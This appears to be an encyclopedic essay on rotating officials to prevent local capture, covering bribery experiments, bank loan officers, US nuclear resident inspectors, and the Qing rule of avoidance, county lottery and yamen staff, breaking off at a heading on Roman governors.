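# Rotation of officials to prevent local capture: from imperial China's rule of avoidance to bank job rotation and AI agents

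## What local capture is and how moving officials is meant to prevent it

Rotation of officials means moving office-holders to new posts, on a schedule or whenever the centre chooses, so that they do not grow too close to the people they govern, serve or check. The worry is old. *Organization of the State* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2021) recounts that Roman rulers appointed local councils but often sent in an outsider to oversee taxes, that the French crown barred its officers from serving where they were born, and that imperial China had a similar ban for district magistrates. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) lists company auditors, corporate loan officers and diplomats among the people who must rotate under such rules. The same worry arises for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, files and messages,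 when they work among the same people for a long time.

Local capture happens when officials come to serve the people they deal with locally instead of the authority that appointed them. Economists call that authority the principal, meaning the person or body an official is supposed to act for.

Suppose an inspector visits the same factory every week. The inspector enjoys the manager's company, and their children go to the same school. After a few years, the inspector mentions a missing guard rail over lunch instead of putting it in the report. Nobody has paid a bribe, and the inspector may sincerely believe that standards are as strict as ever.

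The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to manage this risk since 1978, when it began stationing resident inspectors full time at power plants. By 1980 Congress was asking whether frequent contact with plant staff would make inspectors less objective, according to the NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997). Inspectors usually live in the communities around their plants (NRC, 2022), so the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors.

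### Routes to capture

Friendship is one of several routes to capture, and a remedy for one may not prevent another. Kinship affects an official from his first day if he is sent to govern his home area. Nobody has to corrupt him, because he already has cousins and schoolmates there, and people he owes for past favors.

Bribery tends to take time to establish, because no court will enforce a bribe and the payer has to trust the official to deliver. Repeated dealing builds that trust. In Abbink's experiment, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, pairs of potential bribers and officials either stayed together or changed at random every round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of bribes and the number of bad decisions that bribery caused. In a later pair of experiments, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials returned the favour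 less often when the bribe came from a stranger. German players in the role of firms expected this and offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted. Rotation therefore changed officials' behaviour in all these experiments, but deterred bribers only in some. The experiments are also games, and some real bribery needs no long acquaintance. Cities have bribed Olympic committee members over a single vote on a venue.

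Officials can also come to depend on local people for information. An inspector who learns about a plant mainly from its managers will tend to see it as they do, and has a reason not to offend them.

The last route to capture is shared concealment. An inspector who once let a fault pass cannot report it later without admitting the earlier silence, so the inspector and the inspected now share a secret. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found signs of this at BancoEstado, Chile's largest lender to small businesses. Weak loan officers there seem to have hidden bad loans by renewing them for old clients, who had trouble getting credit after the bank dismissed their officer.

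### What the principal can see

Local capture would not last long if the principal could watch the official, but it mostly sees reports that the official writes. At the Argentine branch of a multinational bank that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, loan officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and also gave the firm a monthly risk rating, so they were grading their own work. Over an officer's first two years with a firm, the ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and worse at predicting default. This drift reversed as a possible change of officer approached.

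A principal with enough staff can check on officials directly instead of relying on reports. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, agency managers talk to resident inspectors several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year where practicable, and ask the plant's managers about them. They check whether inspectors independently verify what plant staff tell them. They look for antagonism as well as partiality, since an inspector with a grudge is not objective either. This takes managers a lot of time, and a ruler whose governors were weeks away from the capital could do little of it. Much of the appeal of moving officials is that the principal only needs to know how long each one has been in a post.

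### Three instruments

A *rule of avoidance* bans officials from serving in their home area or alongside their kin. It addresses ties that exist before the posting, but not those an outsider forms after arriving. It also gives up any benefits of having a local in the post. Xu and colleagues found that members of India's elite civil service who served in their home states did worse than outsiders where corruption was high, but better where it was lower.

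There are two ways to limit an official's time in a post. A *fixed term* sets in advance how long one person may hold the post, while *rotation* moves the official to another post, either on a schedule or whenever the centre chooses. Either way the official leaves, which breaks ties that grow during the posting, such as friendship, the trust that bribery needs, and the habit of relying on the same informants. It does not help much against ties that existed before the posting, such as a cousin who already lives there.

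A *required absence* is a compulsory period away from the post during which someone else does the work. It is meant to expose wrongdoing that has to be concealed daily. A bookkeeper who covers a theft by shifting money between accounts every morning can't do so while away, and after a colleague has done the job for two weeks, the figures no longer match. The bookkeeper then returns, keeping both their knowledge of the job and the friendships they made in it.

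A new official may find more problems than their predecessor did even when neither has been captured. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), Jin and Lee found that new restaurant inspectors in Florida reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for differences in strictness. They ruled out capture and attributed the gap to closer attention on a first visit. This is a reason to rotate even honest inspectors, but it also means that a jump in findings after a change of inspector is poor evidence that the previous one was captured.

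### What each move costs

However, an organization that moves its officials loses local knowledge. The most important part is often soft information, which is knowledge about people and places that is hard to write down or verify. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, contrast it with hard information, such as a payment record, which means the same thing to every reader. A loan officer can score a borrower's honesty from one to five, but the score's meaning depends on the officer who gave it, so it is of little use to a successor who applies the scale differently. The person collecting soft information also often does not know at the time which observations will matter later, and so cannot file them sensibly.

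Drexler and Schoar measured the loss. When a Chilean loan officer was away or had left, a client's chance of getting a new loan in a given period fell by about 20 percent relative to the average, and the chance that a client in good standing would fall behind on payments rose by about 22 percent. When the officer was suddenly ill and could not brief anyone, small clients and those with low credit scores suffered most, while large borrowers, on whom the bank had plenty of hard information, lost almost nothing. Officers who resigned had a few weeks' notice and a professional reputation to protect, and their clients' access to credit did not fall.

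Such figures are ambiguous. A client who loses credit when the loan officer leaves may be a sound borrower whom the new officer cannot assess, which is a drawback of rotation, or a friend whose favours have ended, which is its purpose. Drexler and Schoar could not fully exclude favouritism but thought it uncommon, partly because clients of officers who fell ill were able to borrow from other banks.

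### How long should a term be?

If knowledge and capture both grow with time in the post, there is a best length of term. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official's yearly output starts at 40 and each year rises by half the remaining gap to 100. Capture reduces that output by twice the square of the years already served, so the loss is zero in the first year. The principal wants the highest average net output per year over an endless series of officials who all serve the same term.

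| Year in post | Output | Capture cost | Net output | Yearly average if the term ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 2 | 68 | 54 |
| 3 | 85 | 8 | 77 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 18 | 74.5 | **64.9** |
| 5 | 96.25 | 32 | 64.25 | 64.8 |

In this example, the best term is four years. The rule is to keep the official as long as the next year will beat the average so far. The fourth year is worse than the third but far better than a novice's first year, at 40. The fifth, at 64.25, falls just below the average. Four years is within the three to five that the Roman historian Cassius Dio recommended for provincial governors, but only because of the numbers invented for this example. Terms close to four years do almost as well, so the example is more useful for showing what makes the best term longer or shorter.

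| Change to the example | Best term | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 64.9 |
| Capture costs double | 3 years | 58.3 |
| Good records let the newcomer start at 70 | 3 years | 79.2 |
| Each move costs a further 10 | 5 years | 62.8 |
| Capture costs fall to a quarter | 7 years | 76.5 |

In the third row, good records improve everyone's performance but make long service less attractive, because they help the newcomer most (output now runs 70, 85, 92.5, 96.25, 98.1). Replacing someone therefore loses less output, so the principal can do it before capture sets in. The resignations in Chile suggest that a proper briefing can provide some of the same benefit. The nuclear agency pursues the same end by typically allowing about three months of overlap between an incoming resident inspector and the outgoing one (NRC, 2026).

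That agency has been adjusting the length of its inspectors' tours for over four decades. It first set a limit of three years, then raised it to five in 1981, when inflation and high mortgage rates made relocation painful. It dropped the limit in January 1984. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out that inspectors needed one to two years to get to know a plant, which left them little time at full proficiency. The agency restored the five-year limit in 1988. The NRC paper of 1997 credits that limit with helping to preserve objectivity but does not measure objectivity. It does report that losses from the programme had doubled in three years, to 22 percent of inspectors, and that resident inspectors below senior rank had been at their current site for an average of only 1.4 years.

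The limit then stayed at seven years until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it to ten. Staff had advised them that existing safeguards were enough to detect any loss of objectivity, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports. In the example's terms, the staff were claiming that supervision had reduced the harm capture does. The commissioners' own reason, given in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), was continued difficulty in filling the posts, which is closer to the row about the cost of moving. A staffing shortage is a good reason for longer tours, but it isn't evidence that the risk of capture has fallen.

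The example leaves out two important things. One is the permanent staff, who stay in place when the official above them changes. In the table, capture falls to zero each time a new official arrives, but this doesn't happen if local interests have captured the clerks. An official who knows nothing yet is the most likely to sign whatever the clerks prepare, so short terms then shift power to the clerks.

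The other is that officials know their term will end and behave accordingly. This helped with the Argentine loan officers, whose reports became more candid, but it can also do serious harm. *Rotation, Performance Rewards, and Property Rights* (Li 2019) models a local politician facing an entrepreneur who has already sunk money into a project. A politician with long tenure learns how profitable the project is and can demand as much as it will bear, so the local knowledge listed in the table purely as a benefit is what makes this abuse possible. A politician who expects to leave very soon has little stake in the project's future and may seize the capital. Terms can therefore be too short as well as too long, even apart from the time it takes to learn the job. Li's remedy is to combine rotation with rewards for results, because officials who hope for promotion have something to lose if they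 plunder a district before leaving. But the same rewards make inside knowledge more valuable to officials, so the stronger the rewards, the more often the principal has to move them.

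## The Chinese rule of avoidance and the Qing county magistrate

For most people in imperial China, the government meant the county magistrate. Under the last dynasty, the Qing (1644–1911), an average county had about 100,000 inhabitants (Liu and Zhang 2023, *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance*). The magistrate collected their taxes, judged their lawsuits and criminal cases, and organised relief after floods and droughts. By law he could not serve in his home province. This rule of avoidance was by then some 1,500 years old.

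Bó and Chen (2021), in *Designing Heaven’s Will*, date the rule to the second century, under the Han dynasty, long before China selected officials by examination. An unsigned encyclopedia entry, *Rule of avoidance*, credits the Sui dynasty (581–618) with setting terms of three or four years and barring officials from taking their parents, or sons over fifteen, to their posts. That dating is doubtful because other accounts attribute both measures to the Han.

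From the tenth century onwards, the better-recorded changes concern how officials got their posts. Under the Song (960–1279), candidates chose in order of degree and examination result, each naming a vacancy that officials then approved or refused. The Ming (1368–1644) stopped asking for preferences and had the Board of Personnel, the ministry in charge of appointments, assign the posts. By the late sixteenth century, factions interfered so heavily that a candidate's clan mattered more than his ability. Rival clans all wanted their own people in their home regions, so in 1594 the Board began to draw lots, which favoured none of them. Officials soon learned to rig the draw so that candidates who had bribed them got the best posts.

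### The Qing rules and the lottery

The Qing kept both the bans and the lottery. An official could not serve in his native province or alongside a relative, former teacher or former student. Bó and Chen regard the home-province ban as the fundamental one because most men's relatives came from the same region, so the ban usually separated officials from their families too. A magistrate's nominal term was three years, after which his superiors evaluated him and could promote, transfer or demote him.

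From 1644 to 1824, a newly qualified man reached a county as follows.

1. He became eligible, usually by earning one of the two highest examination degrees, "advanced scholar" or the lower "recommended man". Others paid for eligibility or rose from clerk. A standard group of 17 candidates for magistracies contained five advanced scholars, five recommended men, four who had paid and three former clerks.
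2. Every second month the Board counted the vacant magistracies and took the same number of candidates from the queues.
3. In public, with officials of the Censorate (a supervisory agency) watching, the supervisor drew a sealed name from one tube and a sealed county from another.
4. If the county lay in the man's home province, the supervisor put it aside and drew again until he found one the man could take. The rejected counties then went back into the tube.
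5. A man for whom only home-province counties remained returned to the queue, and those counties stayed vacant until the next draw.
6. The new magistrate had an audience with the emperor, after which the court could still change the assignment.

The fifth step caused trouble because the last county left could be in the remaining man's home province. Suppose that two men, one from Shandong and one from Hunan, are to fill two counties, one in Shandong and one in Sichuan. If the Hunan man's name comes out first and he draws Sichuan, the Shandong man cannot take the only county left. This happens one time in four. Larger pools make this problem rarer, but the Qing had made the pools smaller by holding a separate draw for each type of post, so that men with high degrees would not end up in low-ranking jobs.

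In 1824 the Board changed the order so that men whose home province was among the vacancies drew first. In the example, the Shandong man always gets Sichuan and the Hunan man takes Shandong. Bó and Chen show that the new order could only reduce the number of unfilled posts. The average wait for an advanced scholar to become a magistrate also fell, from 8 years in 1796–1820 to 5.5 years in 1821–1850, although other things may have contributed.

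### Hard counties and the governors who filled them

The lottery took no account of how hard a county was to govern. Koss, in *Political Geography of Empire*, describes how the Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1722, dealt with this. Within a year he had begun to exempt counties on the main waterways and let provincial governors choose their magistrates. Jin Hong, an official in Guangxi, then proposed a more general scheme, which the Board put into force in 1732. Each county could carry up to four labels:

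- *chong* ("thoroughfare"), for places on busy highways
- *fan* ("troublesome"), for places with a lot of complicated official business
- *pi* ("wearisome"), for places that tended to fall behind on taxes
- *nan* ("difficult"), for places with violent customs and frequent theft

Governors filled the counties that had three or four labels. They were supposed to choose men who had already held office, and they mostly did. Among the 107 magistrates serving in Shandong in 1800, novices held 20 percent of the posts with four labels and 32 percent of those with three, but well over 60 percent of the posts in routine counties. The Board could refuse a governor's choice. When the magistrate's post in Yutai County fell vacant that year, the Board rejected the first nominee as too inexperienced. The governor eventually proposed an assistant magistrate with more than five years in that job, and the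 Board accepted him.

But governors who could choose magistrates could also sell the posts. Chen Juecheng, a magistrate in Shandong, wanted to move to Pu County. He gave 1,000 taels of silver to a prefect, who used it to buy a jade plaque for the governor, Guo Tai. Guo Tai recommended Chen to the throne, and Chen then paid him another 1,000 taels in cash. Guo Tai had also been pressing the court to upgrade counties in the wealthy area along the Grand Canal, which Koss reads as a way to get more posts worth selling. The court sentenced him to death in 1782, but many of his county labels stayed in place until the end of the dynasty. A ban on serving at home does not prevent this kind of corruption, because Chen could have had no ties to Pu County and still have owed his post more to the governor than to the emperor.

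### How long officials actually stayed

Few magistrates completed the nominal three years. Chu and Saywell (1984), in *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty*, give these figures for posts below the top of the provincial hierarchy:

| Office | Period | Tenures under three years | Tenures under one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| District (county) magistrate | 1644–1911 | 78.8% | 49.0% |
| Prefect | 1644–1911 | 76.1% | 46.7% |
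| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 89.6% | 40.1% |
| Financial commissioner | 1796–1908 | 81.6% | 45.9% |

The governors-general were at the top, and most of them oversaw two provinces and had military as well as civil powers. They averaged 2.9 years in a posting. This varied little between regions, with an average of 3.4 years in Zhili, around the capital, and 2.4 in Huguang.

There is little evidence that these short tenures reflect a policy of keeping officials weak. The Qing rulers were Manchus, a small minority governing a Han Chinese majority. If they had used short postings mainly against people they distrusted, Manchu governors-general should have stayed longer than Han Chinese ones. They stayed for slightly less time, two years and seven months against two years and nine months. Many departures had ordinary causes, such as illness or the duty to mourn a parent. More than a third of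 the magistrates who left within a year went to higher positions. Punishment was common too, and about a quarter of governor-general tenures ended in demotion or dismissal.

Whatever the causes, about half of all magistrates' postings were shorter than the time a nuclear inspector needs to get to know one plant.

The lottery could not keep up with this turnover. On paper the Board drew 23 names a month for 944 counties, about 70 percent of the total, which was enough only if magistrates stayed about three and a half years. Koss found that in 1750 the monthly draw placed only about ten magistrates, at most 33 percent of all those appointed. The share fell to 22 percent by 1800 and 18 percent by 1850. Governors filled much of the gap. Under a scheme of 1752, some degree holders drew lots only for a province, and its governor later assigned them a county. In *清代、督撫による地方官人事からみる王朝統治の一側面*, Yamamoto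 (山本) finds that governors asked for more appointments than the rules allowed. They seem to have done this to make appointments more efficient and avoid leaving posts empty.

### What the random assignment shows

Liu and Zhang, by contrast, hold that the lottery covered about three-quarters of county posts and that the Board applied it strictly. They use it as a natural experiment to test whether magistrates who had passed the higher examinations governed better than those who had bought their eligibility, inherited it or gained it by recommendation. This is ordinarily hard to test because well-connected men may get easier counties, but assigning posts by lottery removes that problem.

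Their main sample has 7,546 appointments in 493 lottery counties across eight provinces, from 1736 to 1795. They compared outcomes in the same county under examination graduates and under other magistrates, allowing for changes that affected all counties in a given year. When a disaster struck the region, a county under a graduate was 1.54 percentage points more likely to provide relief than one under another magistrate, where the rate was 5.48 percent. Graduates also had a better record of meeting tax targets and were more likely to build schools. They finished criminal cases about 0.6 months, or 5 percent, sooner, and the Ministry of Justice did not overturn more of their decisions.

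These findings suggest that even a magistrate who served only temporarily made a difference, but they don't test the rule of avoidance, because the law required both kinds of magistrate to be outsiders. When Liu and Zhang added the identity of the individual magistrate to their model of how long cases took, the share of variation it explained rose from about 20 to 30 percent. Some of that rise is mechanical, because adding variables never makes a model fit worse, but the differences in relief and taxes also suggest that individual magistrates mattered.

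The disagreement with Koss about the lottery affects how far to trust these results. The two accounts could both be right if counties outside the lottery changed magistrates about six times as often as those in it, which would let a lottery covering three-quarters of posts make only a third of appointments. That is hard to believe. It is more likely that governors also filled posts that officially belonged to the lottery, in which case many of the 7,546 appointments were not random. Liu and Zhang show that the two groups of magistrates went to counties that were very similar in population, tax quota, distance from Beijing and much else. This is good evidence that connections did not get magistrates better counties on a large scale. But governors may still have matched men to counties on something the data leave out, such as how troublesome the leading families were.

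### Strangers in the county

The home-province ban and rapid turnover made it very hard for a magistrate to build a local power base. He arrived without kin or old friends in the county, and he usually left before he could make new allies. The court did allow some local influence over appointments. In Qufu, the home of Confucius, it customarily consulted the Confucius family about the choice of magistrate. When officials revised the system in 1756, they gave Qufu three labels it did not qualify for so that this special treatment could continue.

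Magistrates lacked local knowledge. A man from one end of the empire might not understand the dialect spoken at the other, let alone know which families were feuding or whose land records were false. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) describes lower-ranking local officials whom the ban did not cover. They knew the dialect, customs and balance of power in their home areas, and many stayed in office longer than the magistrate. A new magistrate had to rely on these officials and his clerks to tell him what was going on.

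This loss was limited because officials stayed in state service when they moved. Governors-general had spent an average of almost thirteen years in provincial posts before their first appointment as governor-general, so they knew how counties generally worked. Governors could also keep useful men within one province. Wang Daoheng, who was seventy in 1800, had by then served in Shandong for 43 years with only minor interruptions, moving through about a dozen counties. He was never in one county long enough for local interests to capture him, but he must have known the province far better than anyone newly assigned by lottery. The system was worst at preserving soft information about a particular county, which a magistrate needed when two families claimed the same field.

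### Did the rule hold the empire together?

The best argument that the rule held the empire together is that a native magistrate would have controlled the taxes and the court in a place where his family already had land and followers. Over a generation or two, such families could have turned public offices into private ones, as local magnates have done in many large states. An outsider had no such base, and his next job depended on superiors elsewhere. Bó and Chen report that rulers throughout Chinese history saw local powers as a major obstacle to unity, and that the Manchus kept the lottery after their conquest partly to disperse regional power. The dynasty also tolerated vacant posts and years-long waits for graduates, when it could have avoided both by appointing some men to their home areas.

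Rulers' belief in a rule is weak evidence that it worked, because institutions can survive out of habit. The Qing, for example, went on treating counties along the Grand Canal as top priorities long after the area had become a backwater. The timing does not help the rule's defenders either. The Han had a rule of avoidance in the second century, but their empire collapsed in 220 and gave way to centuries of division. Mamizu (真水), in *明清期地方行政制度攷*, a study of Ming and Qing local administration, accepts that earlier rulers put the control of rivals before efficiency, but argues that by Ming and Qing times the centre was so secure that the empire was no longer at risk of breaking up. A defender can reply that the rule helped to make the centre secure, but this is hard to test because the rule applied across the whole empire alongside the examinations, central appointment and short postings.

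A more basic difficulty is that a county magistrate, in charge of 100,000 people, could cheat the treasury but could hardly secede. Governors-general, with two provinces and military powers, were a more serious threat, and the court had other ways to restrain them. It gave them and the governors overlapping responsibilities so that each could check the other, and it dismissed them often.

The rule therefore probably did less to prevent secession than to keep county taxes and courts out of the hands of leading families. This is closer to the advantage that outsiders had in the more corrupt Indian states. Even this smaller benefit depended on the magistrate running his office himself.

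## Clerks, runners and private secretaries in the Qing county office

No magistrate could run the county office, or yamen, alone. In 1901 the yamen of Ba county in Sichuan, which included the city of Chongqing, had a staff of about 1,500. The staff fell into four main groups, and the two largest stayed when the magistrate left.

| Group | Work | Income | When the magistrate left |
|---|---|---|---|
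| Clerks | Drafted, copied and filed documents | Mostly fees | Stayed |
| Runners | Served summonses, made arrests, investigated, pressed for taxes | A token wage and fees | Stayed |
| Private secretaries | Advised the magistrate on law and tax | A salary from the magistrate | Left with him or worked for his successor |
| Personal servants | Watched the gate and carried papers | Wages from the magistrate and tips | Usually left with him |

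Pay was very unequal. In Xinzhu county, Taiwan, in 1888, a runner received 6.3 silver yuan a year, while the magistrate's legal secretary earned 1,000 and his tax secretary 800 (Huang 2014, *Between Informal Mediation and Formal Adjudication*).

Magistrates paid so much because they needed the expertise. The examinations had trained them in the Confucian classics, but the government followed hundreds of volumes of regulations, which it kept revising. In *明清州县衙门陋规的存留与裁革*, a study of customary fees, Bo quotes a contemporary who thought the legal code easy enough to follow but the regulations impossible to master, and who complained that the regulations' only use was to make money for clerks.

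Outside the yamen, the magistrate relied on unpaid local headmen, who reported crimes, settled quarrels and helped collect taxes. He licensed them, but in Ba the sitting headman usually picked his own successor. Many people tried to avoid the job. In 1758 a headman complained that the two men he had nominated had got out of it by taking jobs at the yamen, one as a clerk and one as a runner.

### The quota and the real staff

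In 1901 the Empress Dowager Cixi denounced clerks and runners and ordered every yamen to cut their numbers. Zhang Duo, the magistrate of Ba, sent two replies, which Yan and Cao (*乡保制与地方治理*, 2017) found in the county's archive. In the first, meant for the court, he wrote that Ba had only its legal quota of 13 clerks and 28 runners and could hardly spare any of them.

The second went only to the prefect, whose office was in the same city. It listed 229 clerks and 649 extra runners, with a proposal to keep 100 of the clerks and 400 of the runners and to add more if these proved too few. According to a note on the draft, five doormen had to be listed under another heading because the return could not use their real title.

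Including the other runners and the staff of subordinate offices, Yan and Cao count 1,514 people. These people worked in shifts, so at most about 750 were on duty on any day, in a county of nearly a million inhabitants. The quota was far too small for the work, and everyone there knew it. Other counties also hid their numbers. In *清代县丞初探*, Zuo (2011) found concealment in the returns on the assistant magistrate's runners in Nanbu, another county in Sichuan.

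The Qing government could hardly limit how long people worked in its county offices when it did not know who they were. Some handbooks mention a six-year limit for minor officials, including the yin-yang officer, an official diviner who chose dates for ceremonies and supervised the local fortune-tellers. In *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up*, Brown found no evidence that anyone applied the limit to these men. In 1885 the Board of Rites, the ministry that registered them, complained that sons were serving on their dead fathers' papers and that some counties had issued their own certificates without reporting this to the capital.

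### One lawsuit

Several people handled a lawsuit before the magistrate heard it. In Ba the plaintiff wrote on a printed form that needed the seal of an official scribe. Xin (2024), in *Women, family, and litigation in nineteenth-century Chongqing*, examined 617 cases and found that every complaint on the official form had that seal. The form had room for 336 characters in 1797 but only 160 in the late nineteenth century, so the magistrate started with very little information. He added a brief instruction, a clerk turned it into a summons or an order to investigate, and runners took it to the village and reported back.

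Xiao Chunkui went through this process in Xinzhu in 1888. He accused his neighbour, Lin Jiao, of using a recent flood as cover to fill in an old boundary ditch and dig a new one on Xiao's land.

1. The magistrate asked for Xiao's deed. After Xiao petitioned again, he sent two runners to look at the site.
2. A week later they reported no sign that the ditch was new.
3. Two months later Xiao accused Lin of bribing them and asked for different runners. The magistrate refused, but ordered a further investigation.
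4. More than three months after that, the surviving runner reported some signs of a new ditch after all. Xiao repeated his accusation, and this time the magistrate assigned two new runners.
5. The new pair took four and a half months to report that crops now covered the place, so they couldn't tell.
6. The magistrate had them question the neighbours. They came back with the answer that the ditch had possibly moved.
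7. The magistrate decided to wait for another petition from Xiao, and the file ends there.

Huang thinks Lin probably bribed both pairs of runners. That fits the facts, but a flood and a new crop could also have left honest runners unsure. The magistrate could not tell which explanation was right without spending a day at the ditch himself, and he had many other cases. By then the suit had lasted almost a year, longer than about half of all magistrates' postings.

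A new magistrate reading his predecessor's files would have found it hard to detect delay, because a stalled case left the same gap in the record as one settled out of court. Of the 628 civil cases from three counties that Huang studied, 264 have no recorded outcome, and 154 of those end at the summons. In many of them, the two sides had probably settled with the help of relatives and not told the court. In others, the defendant may have paid the runners not to deliver the summons.

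Each stage also cost money. In late Qing Taiwan, litigants paid 0.4 to 0.7 yuan for a scribe, 0.3 to 1 yuan for a summons, and usually 3 to 10 yuan for a hearing, but occasionally more than 100. They also had to feed or pay off the runners and clerks. A runner who kept the whole summons fee would have earned his official yearly wage after 7 to 21 summonses.

The clerks' influence was less visible, and came from handling every paper the magistrate saw. Lü's guide to the papers of one of Nanbu's clerical offices, *清代《南部档案》“兵房”资料整理概言* (2021), concludes that its clerks affected the magistrate's decisions by writing, receiving and reviewing documents. The office also managed the runners, so the clerks supervised the people whose reports they summarised.

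### Collecting the land tax

Ba county once collected its land tax through local men who each served for a year. By 1760 headmen were doing the work instead, and the magistrate, Wang Erjian, was pleased with the change. He wrote that headmen could serve year after year, which spared him an annual selection, and that they were better at making people pay. Because his own post was temporary, he had good reason to want subordinates who stayed.

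Lai (2023), in *晚清的田赋包揽及其诉讼*, describes how the headmen and tax runners met the deadline by paying late households' tax themselves and then recovering the money with interest. By the end of the dynasty, the accepted rate in Ba was 3 percent a month. The magistrate tolerated this because his superiors judged him on delivering the full amount on time. Many households accepted it too, because the revenue clerks often charged extra fees to those who paid in person. Some of the advances proved hard to recover.

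But the arrangement was easy to abuse. In 1798 a Ba man complained that he and his brother had owed 0.28 taels of silver for a military levy. He said that a former headman claimed to have paid it for them and demanded 2 taels, about seven times as much, and that they gave him the money. Liu and Zhang compared magistrates partly on whether they met their tax targets, but those who did may have met them at a cost to taxpayers that their superiors never saw.

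### Predators or professionals

Ch'ü T'ung-tsu's *Local Government in China under the Ch'ing* (1962) was for decades the standard account of the yamen. It describes the magistrate as an overworked "one-man government" who got little help from his official subordinates, while clerks and runners preyed on the public and nobody could supervise them. Reed's *Talons and Teeth* (2000) challenges this picture, using the Ba archive to show that clerks and runners formed organised groups with their own rules. The clerks had a written agreement to support one another and share out legal cases, and the runners had a similar one. Reed accepts that some clerks and runners deserved their bad reputation.

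Much of the older evidence comes from magistrates and other members of the elite, who had reason to blame their underlings. Liu Heng, who took over Ba County in 1825, wrote that it had 7,000 runners and that he had got rid of nearly all of them within a year. Yan and Cao reject the figure as a gross exaggeration because, by the 1824 census, 7,000 would have been over 5 percent of the county's adult men.

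Reed's evidence weakens the charge that clerks and runners were lawless more than the charge that they exploited people. Agreements on who got which case protected runners from each other, and perhaps stopped the greediest from ruining the trade for the rest, but they gave litigants no say in the fees. An organised staff may even have been harder for a magistrate to control than a disorderly one, because he could dismiss a few thieves but could not easily replace a whole staff that had its own income and did most of the county's work.

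Brown also considers the minor officials who were exempt from the rule of avoidance. Records from Changtai county in Fujian list four yin-yang officers between 1648 and 1687, who averaged about ten years in the post, and nine magistrates, who averaged just over four. Both lists probably leave people out, so the gap in tenure may be smaller than it looks. In Xi county in Henan, one family held the post of yin-yang officer for seven generations, or more than 150 years. Brown concludes that Ch'ü underrated subordinate officials and somewhat overstated the magistrate's authority.

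These officers are better evidence of continuity than of capture. They mainly dealt with ceremonies and diviners rather than courts and taxes, although a magistrates' handbook also put them in charge of the yamen's reception hall and its register of visitors. A newly arrived magistrate would have depended on one to learn what local people expected at a festival, which was fairly harmless, but depending on a runner for the facts of a land dispute was more dangerous.

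### How power moves to those who stay

When an organization rotates only the person at the top, the permanent staff keep the local knowledge and much of the power. Taxes fall due and lawsuits arrive whether or not the new head understands the place, so he has to ask the staff, who can choose what to tell him. Checking their answers takes time, and he can't do it well until he learns whom to trust, so the staff only need to wait until he leaves.

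Local interests also have a reason to redirect their bribes, since a clerk who will still be there in twenty years is a much better investment than a magistrate who will soon be gone. Rotation can thus keep the magistrate honest while the bribes go to people below him, who are cheaper to bribe and harder to watch.

The rule of avoidance made this worse. A magistrate from the county would have had cousins and old schoolmates outside the office who could tell him when a runner was lying.

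The staff had more control over which cases and facts reached the magistrate than over what he did with them. Magistrates usually decided cases firmly at a hearing. Huang found a clear winner in 77 percent of the 221 cases that reached one. Even a sceptical remark on a complaint could frighten a dishonest plaintiff into settling.

Private secretaries partly corrected this imbalance. The magistrate paid their salaries, and their knowledge of law and tax was just as useful in the next county. A legal secretary could catch a clerk who misquoted a regulation. But he was usually an outsider himself, so he knew no more than the magistrate about local matters such as where Lin Jiao's ditch used to be. A secretary who stayed on to work for the next magistrate would have known the county better, but he would also have had more time to form the local ties that rotation was meant to prevent.

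### What the Qing tried

One remedy was to keep locals from making decisions. In 1765 a new rule forbade magistrates to delegate minor lawsuits to headmen. Huang found no case of a magistrate leaving a suit to headmen or runners in his 308 files from Ba, which run from the 1760s to the 1850s. He found 6 such cases among 118 files from Baodi, near Beijing, and 31 among 202 from Taiwan, most of them later. Huang attributes the increase to growing caseloads. The three counties may simply have differed, but a heavy workload is a plausible reason to hand cases over, and short postings could only make that workload worse.

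Magistrates also used their subordinates to check one another. They usually sent more than one runner and often also asked the headman for a report, so that a lie required collusion. But collusion was not very difficult among people who had worked together for years. In Baodi in 1882, a farmer accused a rich and well-connected cousin of taking his land. Within eleven days, the runners and the headman jointly reported that both sides were satisfied, and the magistrate cancelled the summons. Huang suspects that the cousin had bribed them all.

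Official scribes were supposed to keep out the private experts whom officials blamed for stirring up lawsuits. According to Wu's *清代官代書研究*, the scribes in Nanbu ended up behaving much like the experts they were meant to replace, and the government abolished them.

The dynasty did least about staff pay. In the eighteenth century it gave officials large supplements to keep them honest, and a prefect with a base salary of about 100 taels could receive more than 3,000 extra. But only magistrates and higher officials received supplements, so the staff who stayed when officials rotated got none. They continued to live off customary fees. Officials tolerated these fees up to accepted amounts and debated abolishing them, but never agreed. A later attempt to reform official salaries, which Hickey studies in *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power*, began only in 1909, three years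 before the dynasty fell.

Another problem with cutting the staff was that the yamen had to count its own people. The draft of Ba's 1901 return includes instructions, in everyday office language, on which copies to send, and Yan and Cao think a clerk may have written these instructions. If so, one of the people the edict targeted was helping to prepare the count.

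## Provincial governors in Rome and the Ottoman Empire

Roman and Ottoman governors could do more damage than a Qing magistrate who cheated the treasury. They could ruin a whole province, and some had enough soldiers to march on the capital. Both empires moved their governors often. Some Romans suspected that frequent moves made governors greedier, and historians of the Ottoman Empire have asked whether they also gave power to the local families who stayed.

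### Verres in Sicily

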